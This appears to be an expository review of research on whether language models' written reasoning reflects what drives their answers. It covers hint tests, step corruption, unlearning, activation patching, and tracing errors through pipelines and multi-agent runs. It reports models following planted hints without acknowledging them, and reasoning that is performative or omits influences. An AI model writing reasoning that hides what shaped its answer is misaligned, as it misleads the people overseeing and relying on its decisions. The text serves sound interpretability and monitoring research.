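Suppose a tenant only telephoned, and the housing office's decision stage correctly answers that there was no written notice. Someone then adds "A senior officer thinks notice was given" to the prompt, and the answer changes to yes. The written reasoning is that the agent's note of the call counts as written notice because it is a written record, and it does not mention the officer.

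The log is consistent with two explanations. The model may have taken the yes directly from the officer's remark, in which case the answer would have been the same without the reasoning. Alternatively, the remark may have led the model to write a generous reading of the phone note, which then produced the yes. In that case the reasoning did affect the answer but left out the remark's influence.

| | The reasoning mentions the officer | The reasoning does not mention the officer |
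|---|---|---|
| The answer depended on the reasoning | Drove the answer and names the influence | Drove the answer but omits the influence |
| The answer did not depend on it | Idle, but names the influence | Idle, and omits the influence |

A hint test distinguishes the columns of this table. Editing the reasoning distinguishes the rows.

### Planting a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. They built biases into prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that models followed the biases without mentioning them in their reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

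Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered once without a hint and once with each hint, and the hints always pointed to a wrong option. If the answer changed to that option, Young counted the hint as influential and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case. A second method searched for telltale phrases, then sent the remaining cases to three other models.

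| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
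| Someone obtained it without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint is largely due to different definitions of acknowledgment. The phrase search counted any reasoning that reported the professor's view, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning relied on that view. A model can mention the professor and then argue for the same option as if it had relied only on chemistry.

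Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, scored the models from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with almost no relationship to size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the hosted model may have changed, so these percentages depend on the test as well as the model.

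The results also depend on which text the tester reads. In a rougher count of keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, although a short final answer may leave out the hint because it leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a pipeline that stores only final answers would lose most of the acknowledgments. The same problem affects tests of many recent commercial models, which show users a summary of their reasoning instead of the full text.

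Tests that use wrong hints may also overstate how often models acknowledge hints. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The clerk's status line in the tenant's first file was a helpful hint because it pointed to the correct answer.

### Damaging the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed two tests for reasoning that doesn't affect the answer. One cuts the reasoning short, and the other puts a mistake into one step. They ran both tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used these tests.

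One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population have at least four. The team then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning but left the question unchanged. The model followed the altered reasoning and calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

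For both tests, Lanham and colleagues calculated roughly how often the answer differed from the original one, averaged over the places where they cut or altered the text. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed. These are the results for five of their eight tasks:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score when cut | Score with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
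| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied most on its reasoning in the tasks where it did worst without it. But a model can rely on reasoning without benefiting much from it. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point. On seven of the eight tasks, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one.

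Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Accuracy did not rise, so they concluded that the extra computation a model performs while producing text could not explain the benefit of reasoning. That result no longer holds for some models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 newer models and found that meaningless filler raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 51.0% to 61.7% on one of two tasks. GPT-5.2 gained 3.0 points on that task and lost 2.3 on the other. Part of the improvement a model shows with written reasoning may therefore come from computation that the text does not describe.

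A model can answer correctly even when its written reasoning is wrong throughout. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on arithmetic word problems whose written reasoning had been swapped with that of unrelated problems. The models correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar kinds but never wrote a valid chain of reasoning. The paper adds that they may still have done useful reasoning internally.

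*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) points out that cutting a reasoning chain short tests whether the steps so far are enough, while deleting a single step tests whether that step was necessary.

Changing the answer stated in a model's reasoning affects its final answer much more than deleting a step. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested four Qwen3 models on HotpotQA questions, with both the evidence and the models' earlier reasoning in the prompt. Replacing the correct answer throughout the reasoning with the title of an irrelevant paragraph made 40% to 58% of previously correct answers wrong, compared with only 5% to 11% when a step was deleted. A large effect from an edit can mean that the model copied a conclusion from its reasoning and made little use of the steps that led to it.

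### Removing the knowledge behind a step

A model may still recall information from its weights after the sentence stating it is deleted from the prompt. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the weights. They had a model reason about a multiple-choice question, then used a training method called unlearning to make one of its reasoning steps less probable. They then asked the question again and had the model answer without reasoning. They repeated this for every step, starting from the original model each time.

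If p is the probability the model gives its original answer, the importance of a step is:

importance = p before unlearning the step − p after unlearning it

They counted the whole chain as faithful if unlearning any one step changed the answer. To check that they had not simply damaged the model, they asked it 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, 94.8% to 99.5% of those answers stayed the same, and scores on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points.

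Across four models and four datasets, unlearning changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases. In 12 of the 16 combinations, more chains counted as faithful under unlearning than under inserting a mistake. For Llama-3-8B on OpenBookQA, the figures were 44.3% with unlearning and 18.0% with an inserted mistake.

Some of these changes may be side effects, because a chain has about five steps and unlearning any one of them could change the answer by accident. For Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA, each round of unlearning changed 4.3% of the unrelated answers. If those changes were independent, five rounds would change about 20% of answers by accident (1 − 0.957⁵), compared with the 30.7% that Tutek and colleagues counted as faithful. The OpenBookQA result is much further above the rate expected by accident.

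A faithful chain can also fail the test because the unlearning was too weak or the model could reach the answer another way. Tutek and colleagues therefore describe their rates as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided the intervention was valid.

This test shows that the written reasoning expresses knowledge the model uses. It cannot show that the reasoning drove the answer, because the model answers without writing any reasoning both before and after the unlearning. The team also included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, which excludes every case where writing the reasoning changed the answer.

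People were poor at identifying the important steps. Their ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated at only 0.15 with the step's measured importance.

### Replacing the internal states of a step

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (September 2026), tested whether a model's answer depends on its internal states at the words of a reasoning step. They designed the task so that, if the answer depends on those states, each replacement of them should produce one particular new answer. A drop in performance alone would not count as evidence.

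The model looks up a chain of facts about made-up words. Suppose the prompt contains these facts, among others:

- The brin of Tavo is Melk.
- The sorp of Melk is Drun.
- The sorp of Posk is Lirn.

Asked for the sorp of the brin of Tavo, the model should write "Melk" as its first step, "Drun" as its second, and "Drun" as the answer. The test then has four stages:

1. Change the first fact to "The brin of Tavo is Posk" and run the model, which now writes "Posk" as its first step.
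2. Save the internal states from one layer at the word "Posk".
3. Run the original prompt again, but insert the saved states where the model writes "Melk".
4. Let the model continue. The text still reads "Melk", but if the model uses what its internal states hold at that step, the answer should become "Lirn".

Because the words are made up, the model cannot know the answer from training. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane built 250 problems with two to six steps and kept the runs in which the model answered correctly in the required format. They had 224 such runs for Qwen3-4B and 120 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, mostly from the eighth of its 36 layers:

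| What they changed | Answers that became the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Internal states at the stated step | 76.9% |
| Internal states at a random other position | 11.3% |
| Internal states at the fact in the prompt, before the model reasoned | 83% |
| Internal states after the model had answered | 0% |
| The word in the written step | 88.2% |

Replacing the states at a step was nearly as effective as replacing them at the fact itself. The paper reports a ratio of about 96%, though 76.9 divided by 83 is about 93%. As a further control, the team inserted states for a word from an unrelated problem. The model gave that word as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases, so forcing a word into the model does not explain most of the effect.

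Replacements worked in the early and middle layers but had no effect by layer 20, probably because the model had already used the content of the step by then.

Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79% regardless of the number of steps. Qwen3-1.7B's rate averaged 54.8%, falling from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones. Text edits gave the smaller model a score 9 to 19 points higher throughout. It could therefore write a correct six-step chain and then answer without depending on most of the steps in the way this test detects. The six-step figure is probably based on few problems, since there were only 120 usable runs in total.

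### Why text edits can overstate reliance

On matched cases from Qwen3-4B, editing the written word produced the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than replacing the internal states. In 111 cases only the text edit produced that answer, and in 14 only the replacement did. The gap was widest on two-step problems, at 20.2 points, and narrowed to 6.6 points on six-step problems.

Editing a word in the written reasoning can make the model depend on that text when it originally did not, because the model sees the edited word as it writes the rest. Suppose Qwen3-4B had already worked out "Drun" internally and wrote "Melk" only as a record. Changing "Melk" to "Posk" makes the text contradict that internal result, and the model may start again from the text. This is most likely on short problems, which a model can more easily solve without writing anything down, and the wider gap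 on those problems fits this explanation.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore recommend treating scores from text edits as upper bounds. That is reasonable for their task, but the replacement test may miss some real reliance, which would explain part of the gap. The test changes the states at only one layer, so later words can still draw on earlier layers that hold "Melk". Made-up words of different lengths also don't line up exactly. The true rate could therefore lie between 76.9% and 88.2%. Text edits can also understate how well the reasoning reflects what the model uses if the model can recall the deleted facts from its training, as in Tutek and colleagues' experiments.

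### Steps near the end of a chain

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argue that reliance fades late in a chain. They tested three older models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, formal logic and school mathematics. After putting a mistake into one step, they removed everything that followed and measured the model's margin, which is its score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong one:

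loss = (margin with intact reasoning − margin with damaged reasoning) / |margin with intact reasoning| × 100

A fall in the margin from 4 to 3 is a loss of 25%. On school mathematics, the average loss was above 96% for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For Gemma-2-9B on the logic problems, it was −52.5%, meaning that damaged reasoning made the model more confident in the right answer. Gemma got 99% of those problems right, so its accuracy did not show that its written reasoning had no effect or a harmful one.

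Ye and colleagues report that the effect of damaging a step consistently peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a chain and then declines, but only three of their nine combinations of model and task peak in that range. On the logic problems, the effect for Llama and DeepSeek peaks at the last step, so it never declines. As they acknowledge, they also cut the chain after the mistake, so when a late mistake does little harm, they can't tell whether the model ignores late steps or the intact earlier steps already gave it enough to answer.

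Scalena and colleagues provide better evidence from a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. They located the point in each chain of reasoning after which the model would already give its eventual answer, then altered numbers on either side of it. At 20% corruption, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before that point and in 95% when they came after it. The later text often included passages where the model appeared to challenge or recheck its answer. These passages had little or no influence on the answer, though a reader would naturally take them as a reason to trust it.

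*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar pattern for single steps. Cutting the reasoning at a step the researchers had classed as confabulated preserved or improved the answer more often than cutting it at a matched step in the same chain.

### Concepts shared by the reasoning and the answer

A model might use the same internal concepts whether it answers directly or reasons first. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether those shared concepts matter. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognizable ideas, such as academic language about cultural heritage.

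The team recorded the features active at the answer when the model replied directly, and again when it replied after reasoning. They then removed the shared features from the direct run:

effect = probability of the answer − probability of the answer without the shared features

Across five models and four datasets, removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of other features chosen at random had almost no effect. The amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median effect, where 50% would mean no relationship. Some of the features that mattered corresponded to nothing in the written reasoning.

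A large effect can occur even if the written reasoning does not influence the answer. A model could choose an answer immediately, write reasons for it, and then use the same features to give the same answer again. As in the unlearning experiments, the team included only questions on which the two runs agreed. The experiment is more useful as a warning about weaker evidence, because similar internal activity in the two runs is a poor guide to how much that activity contributes to the answer.

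### Influences that pass through the reasoning unnamed

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it omits a hint. An explanation in words has to compress a computation spread across the whole model, so it will leave out some influences. They consider such an explanation incomplete and tested whether the hint could still influence the answer through it.

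Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes for it. Let x′ be the question with a hint, and c′ the reasoning the model writes for that, selected so that it does not mention the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added to the question but the original reasoning stays the same. The indirect effect is the change in the answer when the question stays the same but the reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote after seeing the hint.

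Suppose the probability of a yes for the tenant who only telephoned starts at 0.10. Adding the officer's remark while keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving out the remark and replacing the old reasoning with the generous reading of the phone note raises it from 0.10 to 0.75, an indirect effect of 0.65. Most of the officer's influence would then pass through reasoning that never mentions the officer.

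Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint attributed to a Stanford professor had an indirect effect above zero, meaning it influenced the answer through the written reasoning, in all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect, which bypasses the reasoning, was usually larger than the indirect effect when the prompt gave the answer in metadata, and usually smaller when black squares marked the suggested option. Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint therefore may or may not have influenced the answer.

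The indirect effect may come partly from models copying an answer stated in the reasoning. Reasoning often states the answer before it ends, and the experiment on swapped answers showed that models readily follow a stated answer. Removing the stated answer from c′ before measuring the effect would show how much the argument itself contributes.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly and measured the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 at 16 samples. They take the rise as a sign that the reasoning had been incomplete, but it is compatible with each sample having a low chance of mentioning the hint. If 13% of samples mention it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. At that rate, someone reading a pipeline's log, which contains one sample, would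 see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

Calling the omission "incompleteness" also understates the problem for someone who wants to know why a decision was made. The generous reading of the phone note might have led to the yes, but the model wrote that reading because of the officer's remark. A manager who corrected the rule about phone notes would leave the influence of such remarks in place.

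### When incomplete reasoning is still informative

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They recommend that anyone who offers it as an explanation also test its faithfulness and report the result. They still consider it useful for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava, responding to an earlier version of the paper, do not claim that all reasoning is faithful. The two groups still disagree mostly about how much it proves when written reasoning omits a hint.

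Incomplete reasoning is easiest to defend as an explanation when the model cannot do the task without it, as with the highly serial problems in *Ceiling of a Task*. Lanham and colleagues' algebra results fit this account, as does their finding that models relied more on their written steps when additions were harder. Qwen3-1.7B is a counterexample, since it relied less on its written steps as the lookups got longer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* also found that in the settings where reasoning helped most, the text was often least informative about when the answer formed, though graph route-planning problems accounted for much of that pattern.

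As a quick first check, a developer can run the decision stage with and without reasoning and compare the answers. Lanham and colleagues found that the share of answers that differed was a good predictor of the results of their cutting and mistake tests. If the housing office ran 100 files both ways and the answer changed in five, the model did not need to write out its reasoning to reach the other 95 answers. Those 95 explanations might still be accurate, but the office would need other evidence to show it.

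## Tracing errors through several stages and through agents

When a pipeline gives a wrong result, its developers usually want to know which stage to fix. Finding that stage, called *error localization*, is easier than explaining the decision. If a stage received sound input and produced faulty output, the error arose in that stage, regardless of what happened inside the model.

In the tenant's second file, anyone who reads the letter of 3 April can see that the "not relevant" label is wrong without knowing why the model chose it. But an error in the log did not necessarily cause the wrong result. If the cover sheet had read "Status: no notice received", the last stage might have answered no even with the letter in its input, and correcting the label would then not have changed the answer. The only way to find out whether the error caused the result is to correct it and rerun the pipeline.

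### Checking a claim backwards

Some pipelines produce far too many intermediate texts for anyone to read. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, present a method from Microsoft Research that searches them automatically. It treats a completed run as a graph of texts, from the source documents through the intermediate outputs to the final output. Arrows connect each text to the texts that a model produced with it in the prompt. The check then runs against the arrows:

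1. A separate tool splits the final output into claims, and VeriTrail checks each claim on its own.
2. VeriTrail looks up the texts that were in the prompt for the final output and numbers their sentences. A language model picks the sentences that strongly imply that the claim is true or false. The program discards any number that doesn't exist, so the model cannot invent a quotation.
3. A model reads this evidence and returns "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive".
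4. VeriTrail goes back one step and repeats the check. If the claim was unsupported, it looks at the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something. Otherwise it follows only the texts that supplied evidence.
5. The search stops when it reaches the source or after a set number of "not fully supported" verdicts in a row.

If a claim ends up unsupported, VeriTrail finds the last check the claim passed and attributes the error to the stage that produced the evidence for that check. If the claim failed from the first check, VeriTrail attributes the error to the final output.

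Suppose the housing office has a model summarize each letter, combine the summaries into a case note and write a report from the note. The report gives the tenant's leaving date as 13 May, but the letter gives 31 May. The claim passes the checks against the case note and the letter summary, which both have 13 May, but fails the check against the letter. VeriTrail would place the error in the letter summary.

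A blog post about the method, Microsoft's *VeriTrail*, gives an example in which the final answer stated that problems with repairing electric car batteries contribute to sluggish car sales in China. The closest sentence in its inputs stated only that such problems "may also contribute" to sluggish sales. The texts one step further back did not support the claim either, so VeriTrail traced the error to the final answer.

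### How well it detects errors

Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on summaries of 22 novels and on answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. For the novels, a model summarized short chunks and then combined the summaries in rounds until one remained. The answers came from GraphRAG, a Microsoft system that extracts people, organizations and their relationships from documents, writes reports on related groups of them, and answers questions from the reports. The graph for each GraphRAG answer contained about 114,000 texts. People labeled whether the source supported each of 734 claims from the summaries and 560 from the answers.

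The rival methods compared each claim directly with the source. The scores are macro F1, which averages the F1 for supported and unsupported claims:

| Method | Novels | News |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after three failed checks | 84.5% | 79.5% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after one | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Retrieval of similar passages, judged by GPT-4o | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (entailment checker) | 62.2% | 72.1% |
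| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the whole source | 61.1% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given all or most of the source | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| AlignScore (entailment checker) | 59.6% | 60.4% |
| INFUSE (entailment checker) | 40.5% | 20.0% |

On the news answers, a stopping rule that waited for more failed checks raised fewer false alarms but missed more unsupported claims. Stopping after one failed check caught 89.8% of the unsupported claims, but only 55.1% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Stopping after three caught 55.9%, and 84.5% of its flags were correct.

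Tracing through the stages accounts for only some of VeriTrail's lead. On part of the data, Metropolitansky and Larson kept the tracing but replaced the model that picks sentences with a simple similarity search. This hybrid's best score was 77.7% on the news answers, above the 72.2% for retrieval without tracing, but only 61.5% on the novels, below retrieval's 66.6%. VeriTrail's advantage on the novels therefore came from having a model choose the evidence.

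None of these scores measures whether VeriTrail attributes errors to the right stage, because the human labels cover only the final outputs, not where each error began. Among the claims it correctly flagged, VeriTrail most often attributed the error to the second round of summaries for the novels (47%) and to the group reports in GraphRAG (41%). Different versions of the method gave similar totals for each stage, which is some evidence that the method is stable. But the versions could all share the same mistake, and they could produce similar totals while attributing the same claim's error to different stages.

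### A path that supports a claim and a path that produced it

For a supported claim, VeriTrail returns a trail of sentences leading back to the source. The arrows in the graph record what was in each prompt, so they limit where the claim could have come from. But VeriTrail selects the sentences on the trail because they support the claim, which does not show that the model used them. If three partial answers mention the same law, the trail may run through one while the model drew on another, or on its parametric memory. The entailment checks that developers run on citations have the same limitation. Microsoft accordingly describes the trail as helping users understand how the output "may have been derived". Metropolitansky and Larson did not edit any sentences on the trail to test whether the output was derived from them.

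The evidence is firmer for errors. If the letter gives 31 May and its summary gives 13 May, the summarizing stage made a mistake, regardless of how the later stages arrived at 13 May. Correcting the summary may not correct the report, however. It probably would for a private letter, but a model that misremembers a public fact could introduce the same error at several stages independently.

The checking model can also use information from its training. For example, it accepted a claim that NVIDIA works with other technology giants because it classified Oracle as one, although nothing in the evidence described Oracle that way.

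### Well-formed outputs from damaged evidence

Many pipelines check only the form of their intermediate outputs, such as whether an output is valid JSON (a common data format) with all the required fields. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested how form changes as the evidence gets worse. The 60 cases were based on a US database of consumer complaints about financial companies. Each case had a clean version, a condensed version that had lost detail, a version with required parts missing and a version with conflicting information. For every version, the model GLM-5.2 made a decision, audited it, and then ran an escalation stage meant to recover from any problem. Of the 720 calls, 713 left usable records.

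These are the shares of outputs in valid format:

| Evidence | Decision | Audit | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% |
| Condensed | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 53% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% |

The outputs were better formed with every kind of damage, although the increases for missing parts could be noise. In the same comparisons, what Rahman calls stage success fell to zero from between 42% and 52%.

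The fall to zero is weaker evidence of failure than it appears. An output counted as a success if it had a valid format and the model had filled in a "validity judgment" field positively. All 85 well-formed outputs from clean evidence met this condition, and none of the 385 from damaged evidence did. A model that marks damaged evidence as unusable may be doing what its developer wants, but this scoring counts it as a failure. No person judged whether the decisions were right, so the experiment does not show that they got worse.

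The audit results support the more charitable interpretation. All 141 well-formed audits of damaged evidence reported the damage, though six also carried a flag for false assurance. The escalation stage then did not recover in any of its 112 well-formed outputs. Rahman concludes that detecting a problem is different from recovering from it. Rahman did not test an escalation stage that could retrieve the missing evidence or pass the case to a person.

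Someone who monitored this pipeline's logs by counting format errors would have thought it was improving as its evidence got worse. The log did contain a warning, but it was in the content of the audit's fields, which a format check does not examine. Format errors still matter because later software cannot read malformed output. Even with clean evidence, only 17 of the 60 cases got through all three stages successfully. That low starting point left a lot of room for the number to rise, so the rise might disappear in a pipeline that forces every output into a valid format.

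### Replacing a step in an agent's run

An *agent* is a system in which a language model chooses its own next steps, such as reasoning further or calling a tool. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tested whether an agent's answer depends on its reasoning by contradicting one step and letting the agent continue from there. The agent used GPT-4o, and the contradiction always replaced the first step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scored how similar the old and new answers were in meaning, giving a value S between 0 and 1:

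φ = 1 − S

A φ near 0 means the answer stayed the same. Khanzadeh counted a violation when the edit strongly contradicted the original step but the answers were still very similar.

| Questions | Average φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one run, the replacement step was a denial that humans cause climate change, and the agent still gave almost the same answer as before (S = 0.97).

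The figures are hard to rely on because the paper is inconsistent about its sample. It describes 500 questions but gives an overall violation rate of 76.7% for 30 reasoning traces. The rates in the table cannot come from those 30, since rates of 92% and 96% would together require at least 35 traces. The paper also includes no reruns without an edit, so some of the 0.329 for mathematics may be ordinary variation between runs.

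Khanzadeh infers that much of the reasoning is "Reasoning Theater" and that the answer comes from parametric memory. The test cannot establish this, because the agent regenerates all the later steps. Suppose the housing office's agent begins with "The letter gives a leaving date", and a tester changes this to "The letter gives no leaving date". The agent might ignore the false step and answer yes. It might also write "But the letter gives 31 May" and answer yes because of that correction. The answer is the same in both runs, but in the second it may well have depended on the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* distinguishes silent bypass, as in the first run, and self-correction, as in the second, from a third outcome in which the error carries through to the answer.

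Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and returned to its original view, so corrections probably account for many of the violations. A tester could distinguish corrections from bypass by reading the new steps and, where the agent had corrected the error, editing the correction as well. Single-model tests avoid this problem when they insert a mistake and keep the model from writing further reasoning, but they cannot show how an agent would behave if it could continue.

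### Finding the step that would have saved the run

A developer looking for an error wants the later steps to change when an earlier one is corrected, because the aim is to learn whether the run would then have succeeded. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction turns a failed run into a successful one. If a run has several such mistakes, the earliest is the decisive error. The paper's benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from systems in which several agents work together.

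Three experts labeled the failures by reading the logs, without rerunning anything. This took 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that traces how an error spreads before choosing a step. It raised step accuracy to 32.8% on the benchmark's hand-built system and 50.0% on its automatically generated ones.

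Such scores are hard to interpret because some of the labels are uncertain. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the failures and considered the labels for 14 uncertain. Often the agents had made several attempts at the task in one run, each with its own mistake. In other cases one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

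Definitions of the step responsible for a failure also differ. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier agent accepts it, correcting either step might save the run. The rule in Who&When assigns the error to the agent that invented the fact. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns it to the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until the verification failed.

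Ma and colleagues therefore treat a suspected step as a hypothesis to test. They edit the plan or instruction at that step, rerun the agents from there three times, and count the hypothesis as confirmed if at least two runs succeed. On an easier set of questions, they confirmed 22 of 63 hypotheses, partly confirmed 8 and refuted 15. The other 18 were inconclusive, typically because the agents had not carried out the edited instruction. On two harder sets, 58% and 67% were inconclusive. Some of these pointed to a missing ability rather than a bad step. For example, one agent could not jump to the bottom of a web page as instructed because it had no tool for it. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, editing the instructions solved three failures that had been inconclusive.

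A successful rerun still doesn't prove that the edited step was at fault. The new instruction may have helped the agents work around an error elsewhere, and Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could repair the same failure. The agents might also have succeeded on a second try without the edit. *ReplayRCA* (2026) controls for this by also replaying the original action from the same point, resampling everything after it, and comparing the outcomes.

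Most developers begin with the log, and what it contains makes a large difference to how often the error can be found. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs with a full record of what each agent received and produced. Given the complete record and the correct answer to the task, a model found the decisive step in 30% of cases. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it found the step in 17%. Letting the model also rerun parts of the system raised its success rate only from 30% to 33%.

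## Whether people understand decisions better when they see the steps

A developer can correct a step and rerun the pipeline, but most people who see the steps can only read them. A housing officer reading the log of the tenant's file may want to predict how the pipeline will treat the next file, check whether it got this one right, or work faster. Researchers measure these benefits separately.

### Predicting, catching errors and doing the task

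*Simulatability* is how well someone can predict what a system will do on a new or changed input. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers compare predictions made with and without it:

gain = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

Error detection is noticing that an output is wrong. People over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong outputs. Task performance is how quickly and accurately people do the work with the system's help.

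An officer who learns that the pipeline always follows the clerk's status line can predict every answer without knowing which status lines are wrong. Task performance can also improve while error detection gets worse. Suppose an officer working alone decides 80 of 100 files correctly and the pipeline decides 90 correctly. If reading the log leads the officer to accept every answer, the officer works faster and gets 90 files right, but no longer catches any of the pipeline's ten errors.

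Ratings of trust or satisfaction do not measure these outcomes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised the average rating of its justification from 2.8 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The share of people who then answered the question correctly fell from 21.8% to 17.2%.

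### Predicting what the system will do

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested simulatability with people as well as models. They told participants to predict the answer of a "robot" rather than give the answer they thought was right. The instruction matters because someone who knows the subject can often predict an accurate model's answers without understanding the model.

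Hong and Roth (2026) later compared types of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using a language model, GPT-5-mini, instead of people to make the predictions. They built 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini received the passage, both questions and another model's answer to one of them, and predicted that model's answer to the other. It did this with and without an explanation of the first answer.

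Chain-of-thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18.4 to 24.0 percentage points across three small open-weight models. Naming the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the answer raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points, and a reason written after the answer raised it by only 2.8 to 4.5. Chain-of-thought helped more than the influential sentence even though there was less evidence that it was faithful. Hong and Roth had identified the influential sentence by altering parts of the passage and observing the output.

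Much of that help probably came from information about the questions rather than about the model. When GPT-5-mini read Llama's reasoning but had to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about nine-tenths of the 20.3 points gained from those models' own reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the question to predict was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included the remark that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which any careful reader could have used to see that the passage had no answer.

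An explanation can help an observer predict a model just by making the task easier. This is a problem for the proposal in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to measure faithfulness by how much an explanation improves such predictions. Comparing the explanation with another model's explanation of the same case, as Hong and Roth did, helps separate this effect from what the explanation reveals about the model. They leave open how closely a model's predictions match a person's.

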